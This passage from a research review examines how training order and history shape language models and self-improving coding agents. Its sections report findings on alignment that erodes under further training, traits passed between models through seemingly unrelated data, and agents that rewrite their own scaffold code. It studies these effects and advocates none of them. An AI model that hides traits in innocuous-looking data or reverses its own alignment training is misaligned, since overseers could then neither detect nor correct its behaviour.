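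The effect also shrank as the safety text became a smaller share of training. When the team added the extra text after 49 billion tokens, it equaled about 1% of the earlier training text, and the safety model's refusal fell 9.1 points less than the web model's. When they added the same amount after 504 billion tokens, the advantage was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between repeated runs. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5 points. Adding only 5 million tokens of extra text after 49 billion nearly eliminated the effect too, so the share seems to matter more than the model's age. It is unknown whether 1% of a much longer pretraining run would protect refusal as well.

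The three repeated runs covered SFT, DPO and testing but apparently not the extra pretraining, so chance in that stage could explain some of the difference between the models. The safety model also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' outputs were, so the experiment is better evidence that training history affects refusal than that late safety text makes a model safer.

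Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety interventions started over a full pretraining run. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The interventions, which included rewriting harmful text to explain the danger and adding examples of refusals, started immediately, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or not at all. Until the interventions started, the models trained only on safe text.

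The best time to start depended on how people would use the finished model. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were usually the safest. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, a start at 20% worked best. An immediate start was best when the team used a search method that discards continuations the model itself is likely to flag as harmful.

An earlier start also meant more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues argue that timing itself matters because more data did not always make the models safer. That doesn't follow, since a moderate amount of safety data could be best whenever it is added. Separating the effects of timing and amount would require training models on the same amount of safety data at different times, as Lu and colleagues did.

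Text about AI systems may also affect how models behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The share of misaligned behavior in their tests fell from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in different orders

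Most developers apply SFT before RL. *SRFT* (2025) compared both orders and found that SFT after RL gave worse results on every benchmark. It attributes this to RL reducing the model's ability to learn from later fine-tuning. But SFT might also overwrite what the model learned from RL, and comparing final scores can't distinguish these explanations.

In a related experiment, later training seems to have erased the benefit of earlier training. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model evaluates each token. RL raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average accuracy on mathematics and science tests to 38.5%, but distillation from a 14-billion-parameter teacher then lowered it to 28.4%. A student that went through distillation without RL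 finished at about the same level, 29.2%.

The team also tested whether models with similar scores would gain equally from RL. They trained some students with SFT and others with distillation, and the two groups reached similar accuracy, with the SFT students slightly ahead. After 260 steps of identical RL, the distilled students scored 38.5% to 43.1% and the SFT students 33.4% to 36.8%. Here the earlier stage did affect how much the students learned from RL.

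*PriFT* (2026) reports a similar result. One version of SFT gave a better score than standard SFT before RL, but gained less from RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) cites a warning in Meta's technical report on Llama 4 that too much SFT may constrain later RL. A team that chooses the checkpoint with the best score at each stage may therefore end up with a worse final model.

Acikgoz and colleagues also provide the four measurements needed to test for an interaction. Distillation alone gave 29.2%. Brief SFT of the student beforehand raised this to 35.3%, while improving the teacher with RL instead raised it to 42.2%. Doing both gave 43.8%, less than the 48.3% expected if the two gains added. Preparing the student therefore added 6.1 percentage points with the original teacher but only 1.6 with the improved one.

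### Longer pretraining and reversion after alignment

Longer pretraining usually produces a better base model, but it can make the model worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The researchers call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

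In 2021, Danny Hernandez and colleagues found a related problem. Pretraining on text could "ossify" small models, so that when there was plenty of Python code to train on, they learned it less well than models trained from scratch. The proposed explanation is that ossified weights adapt too little. Springer and colleagues give almost the opposite explanation for the harm from overtraining, which is that weights become so sensitive that even small changes damage what the model has already learned.

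Neither result establishes an order effect, because the amount of earlier training might matter regardless of its order, as with loss of plasticity in small networks. Improvements in pretraining also sometimes survive fine-tuning. *DAiSy* (2026) selected pretraining data for models with 720 million parameters according to how useful the data was at each point in training. After one to five passes of instruction tuning, these models were still 2.0% to 4.8% more accurate than models trained on unselected data, when the tests used the same chat format as the tuning.

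Further training can also undo fine-tuning. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to return them to their pretrained behavior. Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way to compress text, since a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. They argue that new training worsens the model's compression of every earlier dataset, especially the smaller ones. Alignment datasets are tiny compared with pretraining datasets, so the model loses alignment first.

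*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes two predictions of this theory. "Resistance" means that aligning a model should be harder than reversing its alignment. Ji and colleagues found lower training loss in the reverse direction. "Rebound" means that a more thoroughly aligned model should revert faster when training disturbs it. In their experiments, larger models lost alignment faster at first and more slowly later.

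The theory relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and the team did not test it over the whole course of pretraining and alignment. Still, it fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a fixed amount of safety text had less effect as the rest of the pretraining data grew. If relative amounts of data explain most of the reversion, a forecaster could predict much of it without knowing the order of training. But amounts alone can't explain why the same safety text protected refusal when it came last but not when it came first.

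### Runs that differ only in their random seed

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models with different random seeds to measure how much the models differ by chance. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The seed determined both the initial weights and how the training text was shuffled and divided into batches.

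Average accuracy was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers on the tests where all models did better than chance. Both were among the ten largest models, which had 410 million parameters, and they were the only runs with spikes in training loss. Most runs were therefore predictable, but a researcher who trained only one model of that size might have gotten an outlier.

Individual answers varied much more than average accuracy. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

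κ = (p − p_c) / (1 − p_c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_c is the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Between seeds, κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means that the models agree only 62.5% of the time. Some of this disagreement may have little significance, because small models are often unsure between two answers and a slight difference can tip the choice.

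The runs also learned some things at very similar times. An induction head is a part of a Transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will follow it again. If "Mr. Dursley" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" the next time it reaches "Mr." Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form after about 2.5 billion training tokens. van der Wal and colleagues note that this is close to step 1,000 of their own runs, when accuracy began to rise at every size and seed. They also cite a study of the Pythia models in which several other internal mechanisms appeared between 2 billion and 10 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

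The timing is regular enough that it could help developers decide when to use each kind of data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that scientific and technical text contributes less in the first phase of pretraining, when models acquire basic language skills, and more in the next. The benefit of such data depends on what the model has already learned, but developers can predict it if every run passes through the same phases.

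Scaling laws also suggest regularity. Loss falls along a smooth curve as models and datasets grow, which would be surprising if small accidents early in training had large effects on loss. But the models used to fit a scaling law usually share one training recipe. The curve shows that this recipe gives predictable results at different sizes, but rearranging the recipe could still change the results.

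### Subliminal learning and shared ancestry

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a student model on the sequences. The student often came to prefer owls too, but only if it had started from the same model as the teacher.

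A simplified version of their explanation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the network's output on some input changes with its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately Jδ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

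η JᵀJδ.

The dot product of this change with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative. To this approximation, the student never moves away from the teacher's trait and moves toward it whenever their outputs differ, even if the input is a list of numbers. A student with different initial weights has a different J, so the same data may push it in an unrelated direction. The argument covers one small step and doesn't guarantee that the student's behavior will change noticeably.

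Researchers have since disputed how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it depends on LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In the paper's experiments, the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and often disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing.

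In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that much of this came from the training settings. They trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, tuning the learning rate separately for each training method. The student with the smallest LoRA adapter named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning could also transmit the preference with far more data, so the effect is not specific to LoRA.

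A shared starting model was also helpful but not essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested pairs of Pythia models with 160 million parameters. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows the share of students with a stronger preference than every control and, for those students, the typical increase in the probability of naming the animal.

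| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The second row is direct evidence that the order of pretraining data can affect later learning. Those teachers and students started from the same random weights and trained on the same collection of text, but in a different order, and the typical increase fell from 35.3 points to 6.0. The true contrast is probably larger, since the medians leave out the students that did not beat every control. In a second family of models, the increase was 9.6 points for the same pretrained model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points otherwise. (Tang and colleagues trained their own models for the third row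 because they found that the released PolyPythias models meant to differ only in initial weights actually shared them.)

Whether the teacher and student come from the same model matters less when the student receives more information. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and same-model pairs then had no consistent advantage. These probabilities include those for animal names, so the student could learn the teacher's preference more directly.

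Number sequences seem to transmit little between unrelated large models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences in both directions between OLMo and Qwen models and found no convincing transfer. For example, Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original Qwen model.

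Subliminal learning can also transmit skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher from the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model to count letters in words, which it did with 97.6% accuracy. The teacher then answered ordinary instructions, and a copy of the original model trained on those answers. In the best setup, the copy's letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student from the unrelated Nemotron family stayed at 9.5%, about the same as its control. Whether a dataset improves a model can therefore depend on whether that model shares an origin with the teacher.

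### Loss compared with behavior

Training history may have little effect on loss but more on a model's internal workings and specific behaviors, which would reconcile these findings. Some of that contrast comes from averaging. Suppose two models each answer about 60% of 2,000 questions correctly, and on 600 of those questions only one of them is right. If either model is equally likely to be the right one each time, their total scores will typically differ by only about 25 questions, or 1.2 percentage points. Similar average scores can therefore hide many differences in individual answers, and loss can hide even more because it averages over far more tokens than a benchmark has questions.

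Order effects can also be concentrated in a small part of a model's output. *Commutator Memory* (2026) examined small training updates from two sources in both orders and found that a few tokens in the model's vocabulary accounted for most of the difference between the two orders. Such a difference could noticeably affect how a model uses particular words without changing its average loss much.

Induction heads are a specific internal mechanism, but they form at similar times in very different runs, so they don't fit a simple division between loss and internal workings. They help predict almost any text, so training pushes every model toward them. A better explanation may be that models converge on whatever their training strongly rewards and keep traces of their history elsewhere. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, RL rewarded correct arithmetic and neither rewarded nor penalized refusal.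 The two models became equally good at arithmetic but diverged in how often they refused.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. Acikgoz and colleagues trained students of similar accuracy with the same RL, which rewarded correct answers directly, but the students finished with different accuracy. The RL lasted only 260 steps. The students that had started with distillation were still improving at the end, while those that had started with SFT had stalled by step 100.

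## Self-improving coding agents: what lineages show

Self-improving coding agents keep a language model's weights fixed and edit the scaffold, so most of their history is in code that people can read, copy and undo. Researchers also save each version with its parent and test results, a record that few training runs produce.

### A tree of versions

A self-improving coding agent starts as a small program around a language model, often with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent receives a copy of its own source code and writes a change to it, which produces a new version, or child. Researchers run the child on programming tasks, and a search rule picks a version to modify next. Repeating these steps grows a tree of versions in which every branch is a lineage. The usual tests are SWE-bench, which uses real issues from open-source projects, and Polyglot, a set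 of exercises in several programming languages.

The best-known self-improving coding agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It keeps an archive of every version that runs and can still edit code. When it picks a parent, it favors versions with high scores and few children, but any version in the archive can be chosen. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code.

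Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included a tool for replacing specific text instead of whole files, and a routine that attempts a task several times and picks the best result.

### Weak ancestors and strong descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. Later versions on the same branch still beat all their predecessors. Sakana AI co-developed the system, and its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes some of these weaker ancestors as instrumental to later breakthroughs.

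A search that accepted only immediate gains would have rejected both versions, but it might still have reached 50% by another route. The dips could also be due to chance. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks has a standard error of up to 6 percentage points on a 60-task test, so a child can easily score below its parent without being worse.

The evidence that a search needs weak ancestors is thin. Zhang and colleagues found that the Darwin Gödel Machine did worse without an archive, but that control always modified its latest working version, even if the one before it was better, so it lacked selection as well as an archive. A closer comparison is with the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies the best version so far. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) started both systems from the same agent, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Darwin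 Gödel Machine reached 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, a difference of two tasks, although errors had stopped SICA less than halfway through its budget. On Polyglot, the scores were 27.1% and 25.4%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on the assumption that a better coder is better at improving itself. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalyzed its runs and found no sign that better parents make better edits. The reanalysis measured the parent's quality and the child's gain on separate halves of the tasks, because a parent with a lucky score tends to have children that look worse by comparison. The slope of the child's gain against the parent's quality was −0.15, with a confidence interval from −0.35 to +0.02.

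The runs did differ in how often an edit produced a working agent. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, 43% of attempts worked in the first half of the run and 55% in the second. When the original agent made all the edits, the rate fell from 42% to 23%. An editor may therefore need to change along with the code it edits, in which case how easily an agent can be changed further would depend on its history. But the two rates come from separate runs, and the agents being edited had also developed differently.

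### Clade metaproductivity

Wang and colleagues argue that a search should rate an agent by its likely descendants instead of its own score. They borrow the word "clade" from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

CMP(T, a) = E[ max U(a′) ], with a′ ranging over C(T_B, a).

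Here a is the agent, T is the current tree, T_B is the tree when the budget runs out, C(T_B, a) is the clade of a in that tree, and U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. The expectation averages over all the ways the rest of the search could go. This form assumes that the search identifies its best agent. The general definition uses the score of whichever agent the search would select. CMP depends on the search rule and the remaining budget as well as on the agent.

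Nobody can observe CMP during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling test results:

estimated CMP(a) = S / (S + F),

where S and F are the numbers of tests that all the agents in the clade have passed and failed so far. This is an average, whereas CMP depends on the best descendant. Suppose a clade contains one agent that solves 30% of its tasks and another that solves 60%. With 20 tests each, the pooled estimate is 45%. With 10 tests for the weaker agent and 50 for the stronger one, it is 55%, much closer to the best. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore gives more tests to agents that are doing well.

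To choose a parent, it draws a random number for each agent from a Beta distribution with parameters τ(1 + S) and τ(1 + F), and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The draws vary widely for clades with few tests, so new lineages can still be chosen. The factor τ grows as the budget runs out, so the choices become less random.

Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the true CMP could use it to implement a Gödel machine. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

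- Only the performance of the final agent counts.
- An agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when the test happens or what happened before it.
- Finding proofs costs nothing.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

In the proof, the Gödel machine makes one decision at a time. Given its current version, a new child and the remaining budget, it must keep one of the two versions as the next parent. All later versions it can reach descend from the one it keeps, so the expected final result of keeping a version is that version's CMP, and the best decision is to keep the version with the higher CMP. The theorem applies to the true CMP and gives no guarantee for the pooled estimate.

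### How well the current score predicts later progress

Wang and colleagues examined the finished trees to find out whether current scores predict productivity. They measured each agent's productivity as the highest score among its descendants. The table shows how productivity correlated with the measure each system uses to judge an agent. The weighted figures give more weight to judgments based on more tests.

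| System and measure | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin: agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley: pooled score of descendants | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

(The paper's text gives the last figure as 0.8783.) The estimate for the Huxley system left out the agent's own tests and the branch containing its best descendant, so that it did not include the result it was meant to predict.

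If an agent's current score summarized its prospects, agents with equal scores would have equally good descendants on average, given the same number of further attempts. Squaring the weighted correlations shows that a straight-line prediction from an agent's own score accounts for only 8% to 20% of the variation in its measured productivity. Taken at face value, this means the score misses most of what matters for an agent's future, as we would expect if development were path dependent.

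But the measure would produce weak correlations even if upgrades were independent. Suppose four successive versions score 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%, with each edit adding 5 points. The last version is the best descendant of each of the first three, so all three have a measured productivity of 55%, regardless of their own scores. More generally, an agent's measured productivity is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, while its own score is usually lower than theirs, so the starting agent always has the highest measured productivity in the tree and often one of the lowest scores.

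Noise weakens the correlation further. If real differences between agents have a standard deviation of 5 points, and test noise with the same standard deviation affects both an agent's score and its best descendant's, a perfect correlation would appear as 0.5. SICA's sample is also small. It tests each version on the full set of tasks and stopped after 360 tests on SWE-bench, so its tree apparently had about six agents, at most five of them with descendants. A correlation of 0.444 among five agents is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.95.

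Selection may have improved the Huxley system's own figures. The system creates more children in clades with high pooled scores, and a clade with more children has more chances to produce a high maximum score. Its estimate also uses results from descendants, which a new agent doesn't have. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) points out that the system therefore rates every untested agent the same, whatever edit produced it.

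Darzi and colleagues tried to predict the result of an edit before running it, using the parent's score and eight numbers that summarize the edit's text. The rank correlation between predicted and measured results was only 0.18 to 0.34 across two language models and two benchmarks. They also ran twelve searches per setting with each selection method. Huxley-style selection beat selection by the parent's score in all four settings, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. But it tested at least six times as many children, because the other method used most of its budget to fit its predictor. The comparison therefore can't show that clades are a better guide than scores.

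### Seven changes to the same parent

A more direct way to study independence is to make several changes separately to the same parent and then combine them. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) does this in every generation of a system called ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate). An agent proposes seven improvements to its own code and builds each into a separate child. Automatic checks discard children that don't run properly. The agent then reads the remaining children's code, decides which mechanisms are compatible, and writes a new version that combines them. Ren and colleagues measured performance only afterwards, so benchmark scores didn't influence these decisions.

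In the analyzed run, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the parent solved 60.0% of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. Six of the first seven children scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other scored 3.3%. The combined version scored 81.7%, better than five of the children but slightly worse than the best.

It is fairer to assume that each successful change removes a constant share of the remaining failures than to add the gains in percentage points, since adding any three of the six gains would take the total past 100%. The parent failed 24 tasks, and the weakest of the six successful children failed 14. Two independent changes of that size would leave about 8 failures, and three would leave about 5. The combined version failed 11. If it contained two or more of the successful changes, their benefits probably overlapped, perhaps because several of them worked around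 the same weakness in the original agent.

That conclusion depends on how many changes the combined version contained, which we can't tell from the scores. The agent's instructions in ELITE are to start with one to three compatible children and to rewrite their mechanisms instead of merging the code. If the first combined version mainly contained one mechanism, its score is almost no evidence of whether gains from separate mechanisms add up.

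The test is also too small to measure an interaction precisely. Scores near 80% on 60 tasks have a standard error of up to 5 points, or three tasks. An interaction combines four scores, so its standard error could be about 11 points. All six successful children could have been equally good. If the parent scored 60% by bad luck when its true level was 65%, every gain would look 5 points too large. The highest score in any of the team's experiments with this model was 55 tasks (91.7%), only five more than the best child's 50, which left little room to show a benefit from combining changes.

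Over the whole run, 41 of 48 children passed the checks, and the combined versions used the main mechanism from 25 of them. Those 25 appear to include mechanisms from two combined versions that failed a final check, so fewer probably entered the lineage. Five combined versions became new parents, and the score rose 26.7 points to 86.7%, with two regressions. The first of the five provided 21.7 of those points, and the other four together added only three tasks.

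This slowdown could come from overlapping changes, the ceiling or weaker ideas. It could also be the saturation that *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) predicts once rewrites stop widening the range of programs an agent can build. Not every run began with a large gain. When Ren and colleagues started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, and used Claude Opus 5.5, the first accepted version raised the score only from 71.7% to 73.3%. Later versions raised it to 83.3%. The first gain may have been smaller because the established scaffold had fewer obvious faults to fix, but this run also used a different language model.

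Some of the interactions are visible in the code. In one generation, one child agent reported each command's exit code, which shows whether the command failed, and another read long outputs continuously. Ren and colleagues ran four versions of the command tool on two commands that fail with exit code 7, one silently and the other after printing 100,000 lines.

| Version | Code after silent failure | Long output | Code after long output |
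|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Missing | Timed out | Missing |
| Exit codes only | 7 | Timed out | Missing |
| Continuous reading only | Missing | 100,000 lines | Missing |
| Both | 7 | 100,000 lines | 7 |

The two changes are independent on the first two tests, because each test needs only one of them. The last test needs both, because the tool can't report how a long command ended if a timeout interrupts it. So the same two changes can be independent on one task and interact on another.

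### Joint implementation, validity checks and transfer

Ren and colleagues also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The Darwin and Huxley systems used SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot did not influence any system in the table.

| System | Runs | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE | 3 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
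| Seven changes built together | 1 | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| Best-scoring child kept each time | 1 | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE without validity checks | 3 | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 3 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 3 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |

When the agent built all seven changes together without separate trials, it finished about four tasks behind ELITE on Pro and within two tasks of it on the other benchmarks. Separate trials might help because they reveal conflicts between changes. But they also let the agent leave out a bad change, which would help even if the changes were independent. It's hard to conclude more from a single run.

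Removing the checks had a much clearer effect. ELITE then finished slightly below its starting score on Pro and far below it on the other two benchmarks. A fault in shared code, such as the part that passes the model's commands to its tools, can disable an agent no matter how good its other changes are. This is compatible with independence on a multiplicative scale, where a fatal fault is a factor close to zero. But every later version in a lineage can inherit the fault. The checks were useful but crude, and six of their seven rejections before integration were false alarms.

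Keeping only the best-scoring child in each generation gave the highest Pro score, 91.7%. If the gains from different changes added up, combining several per generation should have had an advantage over keeping one. But the variant that kept one child selected it using half of the Pro tasks, so part of its lead may be overfitting, and it did worse than ELITE on the other benchmarks.

The three ELITE runs finished at 86.7%, 85.0% and 85.0% on Pro, a spread of one task. The agent generated new proposals in each run, so different histories led to almost the same score, much as Lenski's bacterial populations reached similar fitness. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with the same agent and language model and finished within about a point of ELITE on Pro, but it was 10.0 points behind on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 points behind on Polyglot. A forecaster who knew only the Pro scores would have considered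 these agents equivalent. But the agents contain different components, so these gaps are not evidence that the order of changes matters.

### When the parts of an agent interact

Experiments that test every combination of components are better suited to measuring interactions. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an agent scaffold, including tool use and planning. A model that added up the components' separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation in scores, and including pairwise interactions did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Adding the effects is therefore a good first approximation here, partly because tool use alone provided 70% of the scaffold's value.

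It was still a poor guide to choosing the next component. Some components hurt performance on their own but improved it in particular combinations. For one small model, adding any other component to the best combination made it worse. So predictions can be accurate for most scores and still be wrong on the few comparisons used to choose what a search tries next.

Agents that evolved their own components show similar reversals. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) split evolved agents into two components and tested each one separately. In one case the starting agent scored 69.9, one component lowered the score to 69.1 and the other lowered it to 68.0, but the two together raised it to 72.6. The interaction is

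(72.6 − 69.9) − [(69.1 − 69.9) + (68.0 − 69.9)] = 5.4 points.

A search that tested these components one at a time and kept only immediate gains would have rejected both. One evolved agent, however, scored 32.6, lower than the 34.4 that one of its components reached alone. Differences this small could be due to chance, but six of the eight evolved agents did better than either of their components.

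In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the gains from adding each component by itself summed to more than the complete agent's gain. The evolved memory alone raised the starting agent's score from 69.7% to 75.3%, and the evolved tools alone raised it to 73.0%. The evolved system prompt made the agent worse on its own. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that the benefit of a planning component also depended on which language model the agent used.

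Whole scaffolds interact with the language model as well. Zhang and colleagues moved their best SWE-bench scaffold to other models without changing it. It raised the score from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini, and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same edits therefore added about four times as many points with Claude as with o3-mini. An organization that replaces the model in a self-improving agent can keep its earlier upgrades, but they may help more or less than before.

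### Crossing lineages

In the Darwin and Huxley systems, each edit normally starts from one agent's failure on one task, so a useful idea in one branch may never reach another. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lets lineages learn from each other. When agents from two lineages have attempted the same task and at least one has failed, the system gives a failing agent the records of both attempts. That agent looks for a useful behavior in the other's record and writes its own version. The system never copies code between lineages, which avoids inserting a part that doesn't fit the rest of the program.

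The Mendel system also has agents compare their attempts at different tasks, to separate recurring weaknesses from one-off mistakes. On a 60-task subset of Polyglot, the starting agent scored 50.8%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither kind of comparison, raised the score to 77.9%. The Mendel system raised it to 93.2% with the same number of edits and tests.

| | Without crossing lineages | With crossing lineages |
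|---|---|---|
| Without comparing tasks | 77.9% | 79.7% |
| With comparing tasks | 74.6% | 93.2% |

Neither method clearly helped on its own, but together they added 15.3 points, which is 16.8 points more than the sum of their separate effects. But each figure appears to come from a single run. In the experiments by Darzi and colleagues, Polyglot scores had a standard deviation of roughly 4 points between runs. If that applies here, the 16.8-point interaction has a standard error of about 8 points, so the evidence for it is suggestive but uncertain. The Mendel system also chooses its test tasks differently from the Huxley system, which could explain part of the gap.

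Liu and colleagues' theory of these gains can't settle whether the order of improvements matters, because it assumes that order doesn't matter. It treats an agent as a list of features, each right or wrong, and measures progress by the number of wrong ones, so the result depends only on which features are right at the end. The features still interact in their effect on test scores, because each task needs several of them to be right at once. If an agent has ten features and a task depends on four chosen at random, with repeats allowed, fixing the second-to-last fault raises the success rate from 41% to 66%, and fixing the last raises it to 100%, whichever fault is left until last.

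Crossing lineages makes each one less likely to permanently miss an upgrade that another has found, but it can't supply an upgrade that none has found. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is "history-dependent". The method has nothing to compare until there are failures on shared tasks, so early tests influence which edits the system can consider later.

### The same edits in a different order

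None of these studies reapplied one lineage's accepted edits in a different order. The five accepted updates in the ELITE run could in principle be applied in 120 orders, but researchers know the result of only one.

Some of the other orders may be impossible. An edit that improves a function can't come before the edit that creates it, and even unrelated edits may fail to apply if they change the same lines. Researchers could keep the edits identical by applying the exact code changes wherever that works and reporting how often it fails. They could also give the agent a description of each change and have it write the code again for the current version, which makes more orders possible but adds variation in how the agent carries out each change.

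Researchers could run a small experiment with two edits that work in either order, repeating each order several times and then giving every resulting agent the same third edit. Including a version with both edits written together would show whether building them in sequence matters.

Researchers could also use the archives to test whether history affects discovery. They could choose two saved versions with different ancestors but equal scores on several benchmarks, then restart the search many times from each, giving both the same number of attempts. If one version reliably had better descendants, the benchmark scores would not fully capture a version's potential for improvement. This test would avoid the main problems with the correlations that Wang and colleagues report, because neither version would be an ancestor of the other or receive more children.

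Testing two orders would cost roughly $80 at the prices in Ren and colleagues' experiments. If scores from runs of the same order have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point order effect four times out of five takes about 16 runs per order. Testing each of the 32 resulting agents on 60 tasks requires 1,920 task attempts. In those experiments, a Huxley-Gödel search with 800 task attempts cost about $30 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a full ELITE run with around 80 self-modifications cost about $8.

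## Historical evidence: lock-in and convergence in AI research

Researchers can't restart AI research from 2012 the way they can restart a coding agent from a saved version, so evidence about whether the whole field depends on its past comes from historical cases. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how to interpret such cases.

### Early chance and increasing returns

Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Early draws have the most influence. If the first three balls drawn are red, which happens a quarter of the time, red has a 94% chance of ending up in the majority. If the urn already held 500 balls of each color, three red draws in a row would raise red's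 share only from 50% to 50.15%.

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how a similar process could decide which technology a market adopts. In Arthur's model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. For a buyer who prefers B, the payoffs are

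a + s·n_A for technology A, and b + s·n_B for technology B,

where b is larger than a, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and s is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. This buyer switches to A once A's lead, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b − a)/s. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead can only grow.

Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example in *Path Dependence*. Buyers get 2 extra points from the technology they prefer, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 point to its value. Once one technology leads by more than 20 adoptions, even buyers who prefer the other one choose the leader. Until then, the lead rises or falls by one with each buyer, like a series of coin tosses, and takes about 440 buyers on average to pass 20. The market can therefore look balanced for a long time before one technology takes over permanently.

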